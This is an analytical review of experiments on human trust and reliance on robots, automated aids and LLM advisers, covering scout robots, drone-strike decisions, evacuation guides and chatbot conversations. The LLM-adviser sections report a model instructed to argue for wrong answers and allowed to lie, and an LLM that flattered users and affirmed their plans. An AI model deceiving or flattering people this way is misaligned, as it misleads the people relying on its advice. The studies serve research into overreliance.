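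Overall, trust minus self-confidence accounted for about 10% of the variation in use and self-confidence alone for about 8%, so subtracting one rating from the other added little. The pattern also changed with difficulty. With 28 ships, trust predicted use better than self-confidence did, even though most people had the aid on and Patton warned of a ceiling effect. Only 41 people made choices with 2 ships and 45 with 28 ships, so some of these changes may be chance. (For 2 ships, Patton's text gives the last correlation as 0.12 instead of 0.05. Neither differs detectably from zero.)

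Subtracting self-confidence from trust has a more basic limit, because someone who rates both at 9 gets the same score as someone who rates both at 2. Williams and colleagues avoided this by modelling the two separately. They assumed that each is either high or low at any moment, which makes four possible states. These states can't be observed directly, so they estimated them from the ratings and behaviour of 340 people playing a game with automated assistance. In the model, the assistance and the person's latest score change the chances of moving between states, and trust and self-confidence also affect each other. The researchers concluded that the difference between trust and self-confidence does not explain every case. They cite earlier work suggesting that people who are high in both tend to prefer more automation, although a difference of zero would predict no preference.

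Self-confidence may matter most when people choose whether to switch a system on. Patton notes that in a 2019 experiment by Wiczorek and Meyer, in which the aid was always present, reliance was related to trust but not to self-confidence. Participants who trusted the aid less than they trusted themselves still used some of its advice. This is often sensible because people can combine advice with their own judgment, whereas an operator who switches to manual control gives up all of the machine's help.

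### Whether trust carries the effect of reliability

People rely more on more reliable systems, and one possible reason is that reliability raises trust, which raises reliance. Researchers test this with mediation analysis. They estimate how much a change in reliability alters trust, then how much a difference in trust alters reliance when reliability stays the same. Multiplying the two estimates gives the part of reliability's effect on reliance that passes through trust.

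Chancey and colleagues tested this in *The Role of Trust as a Mediator Between System Characteristics and Response* (2015). They had 44 people fly a simulated aircraft while responding to a signalling system that was 90% reliable at some times and 60% at others. The researchers measured trust halfway through to check whether it predicted later behaviour. Trust explained part of the effect of reliability on how often people agreed with the system. It did not explain the effect of reliability on reaction time, or the effects of the system's tendency towards false alarms or misses.

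*Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, an experiment with 88 people, separated responses to warnings from responses to all-clears. False alarms affected compliance with warnings but not reliance on all-clears, while misses affected reliance but not compliance. False alarms affected compliance through their effect on trust. Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether trust plays this role, so Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass tested it again with people supervising groups of robots in *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions*. Patton counts their results as support for this role.

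These findings are compatible with an average correlation of 0.15. Suppose that making the scout robot more reliable raises partners' trust by 2 points and their follow rate by 15 percentage points, and that each extra point of trust adds 3 percentage points to the follow rate when reliability stays the same. Trust then accounts for 2 × 3 = 6 of the 15 percentage points, or 40% of the effect. If trust ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and follow rates have one of 30 percentage points, the correlation between them at any one level of reliability is 3 × 1.5 ÷ 30 = 0.15. Trust can therefore account for much of the effect of a better robot while explaining only about 2% of the variance in follow rates among people who use the same robot.

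The mediation findings are also compatible with self-confidence being important. Patton cites an experiment by Moray and colleagues in which a system's reliability affected people's trust in it but not their self-confidence. Improving a system is therefore more likely to affect reliance through trust than through self-confidence, but differences in self-confidence may help explain why some people use the same system more than others.

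Mediation analysis cannot prove that trust causes reliance, because experimenters can set a system's reliability but can't directly set a person's trust. People who notice more of a system's errors might both trust it less and follow it less, even if their trust doesn't affect whether they follow it. Chancey and colleagues measured trust before behaviour, so the later behaviour can't have caused the trust ratings, but noticing errors could still explain both.

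## Experiments with robots and automated aids

Most published correlations between trust and reliance come from comparing different people. Experimenters can also change the machine, for example by giving a robot a faulty sensor, and measure how people's ratings and decisions change. In some experiments, trust changes a great deal while people follow the machine about as often as before, and in others, decisions change while trust ratings stay the same. The results depend largely on whether people can tell when the machine is wrong.

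### A scout robot with a faulty camera

In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, people went on three simulated missions with a scout robot and searched eight buildings on each. The researchers recruited 160 people online and analysed data from 140, although the group sizes in the paper add up to 142. The robot reported each building as safe or dangerous, and the participant then decided whether to put on protective gear, which took time. On entering the building, participants found out whether the robot had been right. Anyone who entered a dangerous building without gear died in the simulation, and the team had to search the whole town again.

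Some participants worked with a robot that was always right. Others had one whose faulty camera sometimes missed armed gunmen, so some of its all-clears were wrong, though its warnings were always right. Its error rate was 16.7%, which would be 4 of the 24 buildings.

Participants also received one of three kinds of message. Some saw only the robot's verdict. Others saw the verdict and the robot's stated confidence, such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment." A third group saw the verdict and sensor readings, such as that the camera had detected no gunmen and the microphone had picked up a friendly conversation. After each mission, participants rated the robot's ability, and Wang and colleagues averaged these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

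| Robot | Message | Trust | Follow rate | Correct decisions | Successful missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Verdict only | 4.31 | 74.2% | 71.9% | 52.2% |
| Faulty | Stated confidence | 6.15 | 84.6% | 91.9% | 97.1% |
| Faulty | Sensor readings | 6.07 | 81.5% | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| Perfect | Verdict only | 6.39 | 93.4% | 93.4% | 77.4% |
| Perfect | Stated confidence | 6.18 | 87.8% | 87.8% | 94.7% |
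| Perfect | Sensor readings | 6.57 | 93.0% | 93.0% | 91.7% |

When the faulty robot stated its confidence, trust was almost 2 points higher than with the verdict alone, and participants made 20 percentage points more correct decisions. The follow rate was only 10 points higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. (With 19 people in one group and 31 in the other, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of that size.)

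Correct decisions could rise more than the follow rate because the follow rate includes both good and bad advice. Given the robot's error rate, the averages in the table imply that people who saw only its verdict followed about 78% of its right recommendations and 57% of its wrong ones, while people who also saw its confidence followed about 96% and 28%. Per 100 decisions, the second group followed about 15 more right recommendations and 5 fewer wrong ones. Both changes added to correct decisions, which rose by about 20 (15 + 5), but they partly cancelled out in the follow rate, which rose by about 10 points (15 − 5).

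Participants could spot the wrong all-clears because the robot's other sensors still worked, and its confidence fell when those sensors contradicted the camera. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may have learned a rule such as ignoring any verdict with less than 75% confidence. The action threshold would justify a stricter rule for all-clears, since participants lost far more time by dying than by putting on gear.

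Trust correlated with follow rate at 0.43, well above Patton's average of 0.15. However, the 0.43 figure pools people who used six different versions of the robot, and the group that trusted its version least also followed it least. The published averages and test statistics imply a correlation of only about 0.2 to 0.25 among people who used the same version.

The rate at which participants followed the robot's advice correlated with correct decisions at 0.96. This is partly true by definition, because anyone who follows a perfect robot makes a correct decision, and about half the participants had a perfect robot. Even the faulty robot was usually right. If the robot were often wrong, the correlation could be close to zero or negative.

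Follow rate had almost no correlation with mission success (0.05), because the two measures treat mistakes differently. Someone who wears gear in every building will survive every mission but have a low follow rate if most buildings are safe. It is also possible to follow the robot 23 times out of 24 and still fail a mission, if the one exception is a warning. With the perfect robot, participants who saw its stated confidence followed it less than those who saw only its verdicts, but succeeded in more missions. Neither difference was statistically significant, but both would make sense if the extra departures from the robot's advice were mostly needless precautions.

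### High trust in a faulty robot

Participants who saw the robot's stated confidence trusted the faulty robot (6.15) about as much as the perfect one (6.18), although the faulty robot's verdicts were right 83% of the time and the perfect robot's 100%. Similar scores are reasonable if trust is about whether a robot helps people reach their goals, as Lee and See define it. Participants made correct decisions 92% of the time with the faulty robot and 88% with the perfect one, and succeeded in 97% and 95% of missions, respectively. If trust should instead match how often a robot's verdicts are right, at least one of the trust scores is wrong.

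Wang and colleagues make a similar suggestion. In an earlier study by Dzindolet and colleagues, people learned before they started why an aid might make mistakes. People could use that explanation to excuse errors but not to spot them. The scout robot's messages came with each verdict and helped people decide which verdicts to follow, so a robot that sent them deserved more trust than an equally faulty one that did not.

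The high score is still worrying because the questionnaire asked about the robot's ability, and its camera was just as faulty when it stated its confidence. The confidence figures also didn't show which sensor was broken, yet people who saw them rated their understanding of the robot's decisions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 3.66 for people who saw only verdicts. If gunmen in the next town kept quiet, the microphone wouldn't pick up the people the camera missed. The robot would then confidently report that the town was safe, and someone who had learned to rely on its confidence would walk in without gear. Someone who had seen the sensor readings might have noticed that the camera kept missing people, and would have a reason to be careful.

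Wang and colleagues measured trust only after each mission, so their ratings can't show whether participants were less confident in the wrong all-clears than in the right ones. To find out whether trust was miscalibrated, researchers would need to ask participants how confident they were in each report.

### A robot that disagreed at random

The robot in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) gave people no means to detect its errors, unlike the faulty scout. Participants played drone operators. On each of 12 trials, they saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. They rated their confidence in this answer from 0 to 100.

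After participants answered and rated their confidence, the robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants then answered and rated their confidence again, and chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, and the experimenters had reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. Participants never learned which answers were right.

Holbrook and colleagues ran the experiment with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 people online.

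| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their answer when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Change in confidence: kept answer, robot agreed | +16 | +16 |
| Change in confidence: kept answer, robot disagreed | −9 | −8 |
| Change in confidence: reversed answer | 0 | +4 |

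Random advice therefore cost participants about 18 percentage points of accuracy in the laboratory and 24 online on the trials where the robot disagreed. In the laboratory, participants were somewhat selective. If their first answers were as accurate on these trials as on the rest, they gave up about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones. (The online figures don't quite fit together. Reversing right and wrong answers equally often would have left accuracy at about 45%. Holbrook and colleagues report that participants reversed right answers less often, which should have put accuracy above 45%, not at 41%.)

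People who reversed their answers had started with less confidence than those who kept them (49 versus 66 out of 100 in the laboratory). After reversing, they were about as unsure of the robot's answer as they had been of their own. Switching despite this doubt can be rational on a two-option question, where a person should switch even if the other answer is only slightly more likely to be right.

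Firing a missile should require more confidence than identifying a symbol. Participants showed some sign of this caution, as they were less willing to change from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian". But when the robot disagreed with their first identification, their final choice to fire or withdraw went against that identification in 62% of cases in the laboratory and 67% online. Participants changed the identifications themselves at similar rates, so most seem to have acted on their final identification, however unsure they were.

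Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people strongly tend to overtrust unreliable AI. They point out that participants could have noticed how often the robot disagreed and inferred that it was faulty. However, 12 trials give little evidence that a robot is faulty. A person who is right 72% of the time and a robot that is right 90% of the time would agree on about 68% of answers if their errors were independent. In 12 trials, they would agree six times or fewer about 16% of the time, so a participant who saw six disagreements could not rule out a reliable robot.

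In the online experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Those who rated the robot more highly relative to themselves were more likely to reverse. Reversing was mostly sensible given their belief that the robot was better at the task, but they were mistaken to believe this on so little evidence.

The robot's appearance made little difference. People reversed their decisions about equally often for a life-sized robot in the room and for the same robot on a screen. Online, they reversed them 68% of the time for a humanoid robot that talked, 69% for a talking machine that did not look human, and 65% for the same machine when it gave its verdicts only as text.

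### A guide robot in a smoke-filled building

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) staged an emergency after some participants had watched a robot fail, whereas nobody in Holbrook and colleagues' experiment could see the robot make a mistake. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a meeting room to fill in a survey and read an article. It navigated badly on the way for half of the 26 people in the main experiment. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the robot pointing towards an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building. They could also leave through the marked doorway they had entered through.

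All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports that this surprised the researchers, who had expected people to abandon a robot that had just proved unreliable. They suspected that the robot had become an authority figure under time pressure. They also tested other failures with 16 more people, such as the robot breaking down on the way to the room or, during the emergency, directing people towards a dark room blocked by furniture. According to R&D World, 37 of all 42 participants followed the robot, 2 waited beside it and 3 left through the marked exit. The 5 who did not follow it were all among the additional 16. Participants questioned the robot only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency.

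Only 13 people in the main experiment had seen the robot navigate badly. All of them followed it, but a sample this small is compatible with up to a quarter of people in general refusing to. Trust ratings also could not have predicted who would follow the robot, because everyone in this group did (a ceiling effect).

Following the robot is also weak evidence of trusting it. The hallway participants had come through was full of smoke and the robot was pointing another way, so a person who thought the robot was probably wrong might still have preferred its route to walking into smoke. Some may also have thought the robot could be bad at finding a meeting room but good at finding an exit, as its label suggested.

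In earlier simulations, by contrast, people who saw a robot make mistakes on a screen, without a realistic emergency, did not trust it afterwards. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, used virtual mazes in which people chose whether to let a robot guide them. People who ignore the robot in a maze lose time or points, while those who ignore it in a smoky building may have to find their way out alone. Because the settings differ in both realism and the alternatives to following the robot, comparing them can't show which difference made people follow it.

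Other people may influence evacuees more than a robot does. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) describes a simulation experiment in which a robot pointed one way while groups of people ran towards a different exit. Most participants followed the crowd. In the smoke-filled building experiment, by contrast, each participant faced the robot alone.

### Rating trust during the task

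Trust ratings may predict behaviour better if people give them close to each decision. In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023) tested this with 28 people who directed four or eight simulated drones to find and supply tornado survivors. An AI system suggested flight paths, which were either good or poor for three minutes at a time. The poor ones might send a drone into smoke or out of the search area.

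Participants kept a running trust rating from 1 to 5 on the screen and pressed keys to raise, lower or confirm it. A prompt appeared about every 30 seconds. Suggestions arrived in sets of two to four, and the researchers compared the participant's latest rating with their response to each set. Participants could check the suggestions on the map before deciding, accept without looking (in which case the system chose one at random) or reject the whole set without looking.

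Participants checked 81% of the 841 sets. Of the rest, they rejected 96 unread, accepted 23 unread and ignored most of the others. They accepted sets unread more often when their trust was high, and the overall relationship between ratings and responses was statistically significant but modest. The test treated 749 responses as independent although they came from 28 people, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

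Hartzler and colleagues regard accepting or rejecting a suggestion after checking it as a response to the suggestion, not a sign of trust. On this view, trust explains little about the four out of five cases in which participants checked. Checking took only a click, so even someone who trusted the system had little reason to skip it. After checking, participants accepted good suggestions far more often than poor ones (0.71 compared with 0.26 on average), although only 15 of the 28 reported noticing that the quality varied.

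When a mission began with poor suggestions, participants rejected more of the good ones throughout that mission (an average of 2.68, compared with 2.05). They also gave lower trust ratings in the opening minutes (2.66, compared with 2.98).

Participants gave these ratings close to the time of each decision, but the ratings described trust in the system's suggestions in general. Holbrook and colleagues asked participants on every trial how confident they were in their own answer. Neither study measured confidence in each recommendation. Asking participants how likely each flight path was to be a good one would fill this gap, but they would have to look at every path before rating it. They could then no longer accept a path blindly, the behavior that Hartzler and colleagues considered the clearest sign of high trust.

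### Reliance that changes without trust

In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) gradually changed an aid's reliability. Participants judged whether images contained more blue or more orange squares, with a true split of 51 to 49. They answered, saw the aid's answer and could then change their own. Over six blocks of 50 images, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for 40 people and fell from 100% to 50% for another 40. The researchers measured how often participants switched answers in each block and asked them to rate their trust and self-confidence after every ten images.

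Trust ratings did not change detectably in either group. The switch rate rose by about 2 percentage points per block in the first group and fell by about 3 in the second. Neither trend was statistically significant, but the difference between the groups was. Holland and colleagues conclude that people's dependence on a system can change independently of their trust in it.

The switch rate can follow the aid's reliability even if people notice nothing, so this result doesn't show that they noticed the change in reliability without reporting it. Suppose someone's first answers are right 70% of the time, and she is less sure of the wrong ones. When the aid disagrees, she gives up 40% of her right answers and 60% of her wrong ones. If the aid is right half the time, most disagreements occur when she is right, and her switch rate is 46%. If the aid is always right, it disagrees only when she is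 wrong, and her switch rate is 60%. Her habits and her opinion of the aid are the same in both cases. The 14-point difference is about as large as the total change in each of the experiment's groups (10 and 15 points).

Holland and colleagues suspect that the participants lacked the feedback to judge even their own performance, so they may have had little reason to change their trust. In an earlier experiment with the same range of reliability, Rittenberg and colleagues found that trust fell in both groups, while performance rose and fell with the aid's reliability.

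People adjust more clearly when they get feedback. In a 2024 study by Love, Gronau and colleagues, *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, 89 people estimated the percentage of blue and orange in a moving display, saw a machine's estimate, answered again and then saw the correct answer. The machine was accurate at first, then much less accurate, then accurate again.

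Independent errors partly cancel out, so the ideal is a weighted average of the two estimates, with more weight on the more accurate one. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of this ideal weight, assuming people's errors followed a bell curve.

| Phase | Average error, person | Average error, machine | Actual weight of advice | Ideal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3.06 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
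| Inaccurate | 2.91 | 5.00 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Accurate again | 2.75 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.94 |

Participants gave the inaccurate machine about the right weight and the accurate machine far too little. They also gave it less weight after its period of poor performance than before, although its accuracy had fully recovered. As a result, their final answers were worse in the last phase than in the first, even though their initial answers were better.

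Within each phase, most participants gave the machine's estimate a fairly steady weight when averaging it with their own. This simple averaging best described the behaviour of 77 of the 89 participants in at least one of the two accurate phases. Few consistently trusted the machine less, or doubted themselves more, when its estimate was far from their own. Averaging lets a person act on partial confidence by moving part of the way towards the machine's estimate, whereas the scout's partner must either wear the gear or not.

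### The same trust, different behaviour

People can trust two aids about equally but act on their advice differently. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026), 68 people monitored drones with a collision warning aid. Some aids tended to miss dangers and others to raise false alarms, and the researchers made both kinds of error equally noticeable. Trust fell by similar amounts with both. But people complied with warnings more when the aid tended to miss dangers, and relied on all-clears more when it tended to raise false alarms.

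Both patterns are sensible, because misses make all-clears less reliable and false alarms make warnings less reliable. Yamani (2025) reports in slides about the same experiment, *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, that trust helped explain how errors affected compliance but not how they affected reliance on all-clears.

In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (2019), Xie, Bodala and colleagues had 400 people decide whether to let a drone choose where to go or give up points to control it themselves. Half thought a robot was making the drone's choices, and half thought another player was. Participants first watched the drone search for targets, then made their decisions for mapping and firefighting tasks without seeing any results. Among the 200 who thought it was a robot, a statistical model based on overall trust alone predicted these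 decisions less well than one that also included how capable they thought the drone was and how much risk they thought it took.

People who preferred risky options were more willing than cautious people to hand over control to a drone that they thought took risks. Two people could therefore agree that a drone was skilled but differ on whether to hand over control, because only one of them wanted what it was likely to do. People who thought their partner was another player reported more trust than those who thought it was a robot, but they did not hand over control detectably more often.

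Earlier behaviour may be a better guide than a questionnaire to whether people will follow a robot's advice. In another simulated reconnaissance mission, a behavioural measure of trust predicted people's overall compliance and success better than a common trust inventory did. Such a measure is useful for forecasting but doesn't explain much about why people comply, because those who followed a robot earlier may do so again out of habit, caution or trust.

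Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, had 17 experienced US Army aviators handle four tasks at once, with automation available for each. The aviators' trust scores on Jian and colleagues' scale did not predict how much they used the automation, and neither did its reliability, which was 70% in some trials and 90% in others.

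The type of task did affect whether aviators turned on the automation. They did so in 59 of 68 cases for managing resources and 51 for tracking a target, but in only 25 for communications and 24 for monitoring systems. They were also more likely to accept prompts to use it when they felt busier. But with so few participants, a simple correlation between trust and use would have needed to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a link as strong as most of those in Patton's review.

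### Simulated danger, short exposure and preset errors

In all these experiments, the danger was simulated. In Wang and colleagues' missions, participants who died lost some time. Holbrook and colleagues' participants said they took the task seriously, but they knew no missile would be launched. Real danger could make people more cautious about a robot's advice or more inclined to obey it. Robinette and colleagues' results suggest that a convincing emergency can make people more obedient, but this may not apply to a decision to fire a weapon, where doing nothing is often the safe choice. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) describes physical evacuation experiments as daunting to run and proposes using virtual reality to study questions they left open, such as whether the reason for the emergency matters.

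Participants also had little exposure to the robots, meeting the drone adviser 12 times and the guide robot once before the emergency. Even 24 buildings are too few to learn a robot's reliability accurately. A robot that is right 90% of the time will make four or more errors in 24 buildings about 21% of the time, so someone who saw the faulty scout make four could reasonably think it was 90% reliable. *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-Based Recommendations* (Fer, Lafond and colleagues, 2025) is an exception, as it followed 53 people's trust in an AI system's recommendations over several weeks.

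Experimenters also usually make the machine fail often so that they can study how people react to errors. Yamani calls the error rates of about 30% in earlier experiments unrealistically high. If a scout robot were wrong about 1 building in 100, 79% of people who searched 24 buildings with it would never see an error. Experiments with frequent errors can show how people react to a machine they know is imperfect, but they provide less evidence about how people react when a machine fails for the first time after months of being right.

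The effect of stating confidence also depends on the kind of error a robot makes. Wang and colleagues' faulty robot was less confident when its sensors disagreed, so its messages revealed many of its mistakes. A robot whose only relevant sensor had failed might be wrong but fully confident. Stating its confidence could then raise trust just as much while making people's decisions worse.

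## Experiments with conversational AI advisers

Most of the robots and aids in earlier experiments gave verdicts, sometimes with a confidence figure or sensor readings. A chatbot can also give reasons, answer objections and reassure a person that her plan is good. Its reasons might help her spot a mistake, but the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots can produce fluent arguments for wrong answers as well as right ones. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), explanations can make people rely more on AI advice without improving the decisions people and AI reach together. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes a study in which people who mainly used chatbots felt more confident even when their accuracy was low. Several thought the chatbot was more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable".

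People also tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know, so they often can't tell whether an answer was right. The scout robot's partner finds out when she enters the building, but someone who asks about a career move may wait years for the result, which also depends on many things besides the advice.

### Learning how accurate an adviser is

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues tested whether people can learn how accurate a conversational adviser is. In a conversational version of the judge-advisor procedure, participants answered 30 two-option questions, such as which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forwards, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

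The adviser was usually an LLM. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer, did so half the time, or never did. It agreed with the participant's first answer in two of the four and disagreed in the other two. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed, so the share of participants who adopted its answer is a switch rate. The table shows this rate for the LLM adviser in each of the four experiments.

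| Experiment | Feedback after each conversation | Fifth question | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Participant unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | Participant unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | Participant confident and right | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3 | No | Participant confident and right | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
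| 4 | Yes | Participant confident, right half the time | 90% | 55% | Not tested |

The 123 students in Experiment 1 learned the correct answer after each conversation, and they switched less often if the adviser had a bad record. The 128 students in Experiment 2 received no feedback, and the adviser's record made no difference. These two groups took part at different times, so in Experiment 3 the researchers randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. Among those who had conversations, students who received feedback again switched more often with a good adviser than with a bad one (67% compared with 21%). Students without feedback switched slightly more often with the bad adviser than with the good one (48% compared with 38%), but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

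Feedback did not always help participants. In Experiment 3, the adviser argued for the wrong answer in the last conversation, whatever its record. Participants with a good adviser gave up a correct answer more often if they had received feedback (67%) than if they had not (38%). Switching was a reasonable decision, although most measures would count it as over-reliance. The researchers had chosen the first four questions so that each participant had answered two of them confidently and wrongly. Participants who received feedback therefore learned that the adviser had been right all four times and that their own confident answers had been right only twice. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Someone who knew this should have switched whenever the adviser was more than about 55% likely to be right.

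Participants without feedback noticed some of the adviser's errors. In the first four conversations of Experiment 2, participants who disagreed with the adviser switched to its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. Afterwards, they said that the always-wrong adviser had made more incorrect statements than the always-right one. Yet in the fifth conversation, they switched to the adviser's answer just as often if it had always been wrong as if it had always been right. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

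Reliance was high from the start. In Experiment 1, the switch rate rose from 80% in the first conversation to 95% in the fourth for the always-right adviser and fell from 56% to 35% for the always-wrong one. The researchers conclude that trust in LLMs starts high and that people lose it instead of building it up, although they measured reliance here rather than trust.

### Following an adviser rated unreliable

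After Experiment 1, participants rated the always-wrong adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% had switched to its answer in the last conversation. In Experiment 3, only 21% switched to the answer of an adviser with the same record.

The main difference was in the questions. In Experiment 1, the last question was one on which the participant had felt unsure (average confidence 21%), and the adviser's answer was right for about half of the participants. In Experiment 3, it was the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the adviser's answer was always wrong. Jones and colleagues estimate how often people would switch by chance:

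chance of switching = (1 − confidence) ÷ 2

This gives about 40% for Experiment 1 and 3% for Experiment 3. The switch rates were therefore about 21 and 18 percentage points above chance, much closer than 61% and 21% suggest. (The 18-point excess was not statistically significant.)

The 2.5 rating measures willingness to act on the adviser's recommendations, not confidence in its analysis. Participants rated how likely they would be to follow the recommendations if they needed advice in a real situation, where more is at stake than in a quiz. Someone could sensibly refuse medical advice from this adviser and still accept its view about a balloon. Participants also rated how often the adviser had said things that were wrong, which comes closer to measuring confidence. They gave the always-wrong adviser 5.6 out of 7 and the always-right one 3.0, so they had noticed the difference.

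Both figures are averages over about 37 people, and those who switched may have rated the adviser more highly than the rest. For example, the average would be about 2.5 if those who switched gave it 3.3 and the others 1.2. Participants also gave their ratings after the last conversation and its feedback, so the ratings do not show what they thought when they decided.

Switching could have been reasonable for someone who started with a high opinion of such advisers. Suppose a participant expected the adviser to be right nine times in ten, as firmly as if she had already seen ten of its answers. After four errors, she would expect it to be right 9 times in 14, or 64%. On the scale used in the chance formula, 21% confidence in her own answer means about a 60% chance that it is right, so she should switch. If she held her initial view only half as firmly, the four errors would lower her estimate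 to 50%, and she should keep her own answer.

Participants may also have given more weight to the adviser's arguments than to its track record. In Experiment 1, their average confidence on the last question rose from 21% before the conversation to 76% after it, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

### Conversations, hints and human advisers

To find out how much the arguments mattered, Jones and colleagues replaced the conversation with a hint for half the participants in Experiment 3. The hint was a single message from an "LLM Assistant" stating which answer was correct. Overall, 42% of participants switched answers after a conversation and 17% after a hint. With feedback, 25% switched after a hint from an assistant with a good record and 6% after one from an assistant with a bad record. Without feedback, the rates were 19% and 16%. People therefore learned from feedback even when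 they saw only hints, so this learning did not require rapport with the assistant.

Conversation also seems to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. In the first four rounds without feedback, participants who disagreed with the assistant switched to its answer after a conversation 81% of the time when it was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. With hints, the rates were 25% and 32%. Conversation made the assistant more persuasive in both cases, but much more so when it was right.

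This advantage depended on how sure people were at the start. Jones and colleagues combined conversations from all four experiments in which the adviser's record could not explain the result. At 50% confidence, a true answer was about 1 percentage point more persuasive than a false one. At 90% confidence, the gap was about 17 points. People who feel sure may know enough to find the flaw in a false argument, but people mostly seek advice when they are unsure.

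In Experiment 4, some participants were advised by another participant instead of an LLM. The researchers also told these human advisers to argue for an assigned answer, and everyone received feedback. Across all conversations, including those where the adviser agreed with them, participants ended up with the LLM's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. A good record made the LLM more persuasive, but not the human advisers. In the last conversation, 90% of participants switched to the LLM's answer if it had always been right, and 55% did if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%.

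These human advisers were not experts, and they often had to defend answers they had not chosen. When arguing for the truth, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the LLM. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the LLM's. A participant who learned that such an adviser had been right might still have doubted the adviser's reasons. The result therefore does not show that people would prefer an LLM to a knowledgeable person.

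The researchers also found that LLMs that flattered participants were more likely to persuade them, even when the flattery came in the first message. But the researchers did not assign flattery at random, and an LLM might flatter people who already seem to be changing their minds. Participants who enjoyed effortful thinking were harder to persuade, but those who said they had studied the relevant subject were not.

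### Approval without a change in behaviour

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found that people approved of an AI adviser but acted much as they would have without it. Of the 572 people in their experiment, about 420 entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision. Before deciding, participants discussed the choice with an LLM, with another participant, or with no one. Those with an adviser stated a provisional amount before the discussion. The researchers told them truthfully which kind of adviser they had, but only 64% of those with a human adviser believed they had talked to a person.

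| Measure | LLM adviser | Human adviser | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness, from 1 to 7 | 5.64 | 4.35 | |
| How convincing the advice was | 5.01 | 3.45 | |
| How much it changed the participant's mind | 2.92 | 2.43 | |
| Confidence in the decision | 82.7 | 83.4 | 78.7 |
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |

The differences in trustworthiness and persuasiveness were large, at about 0.9 standard deviations. The differences in donations and confidence were not statistically significant.

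The paper's title also says that neither kind of advice changes behaviour, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The published statistics imply that, compared with no advice, the LLM's effect on the average donation could range from a fall of about £10 to a rise of about £1. A £10 fall would be a third of what people gave without advice. The comparison between the two kinds of adviser is a little more precise, with a 95% confidence interval from about £8 less with the LLM to £3 more.

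Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. Four people cut their planned donation by more than £50 after talking to an adviser, and one raised it by more than £50. But such large changes were rare, and the amount people first planned to give accounted for about 69% of the variation in what they finally gave.

The effect was small partly because the LLM rarely challenged participants. In 87% of conversations it affirmed what the participant planned to do, compared with 47% for human advisers. When advisers suggested an amount, the LLM's average was £36.70 and the humans' was £35.90. But when Maier and colleagues asked the LLM directly how to divide the money, it allocated the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. They conclude that it adapted to the user's point of view in conversation.

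If a person plans to give £30 and the adviser calls £30 a generous choice, she can follow the advice completely without changing her donation. She could also sincerely rate the adviser as trustworthy and convincing. The experiment therefore shows that people can approve of an adviser without changing their behaviour, but it doesn't show that they ignored an adviser they trusted. Her weight of advice is undefined because the advice matches her first answer.

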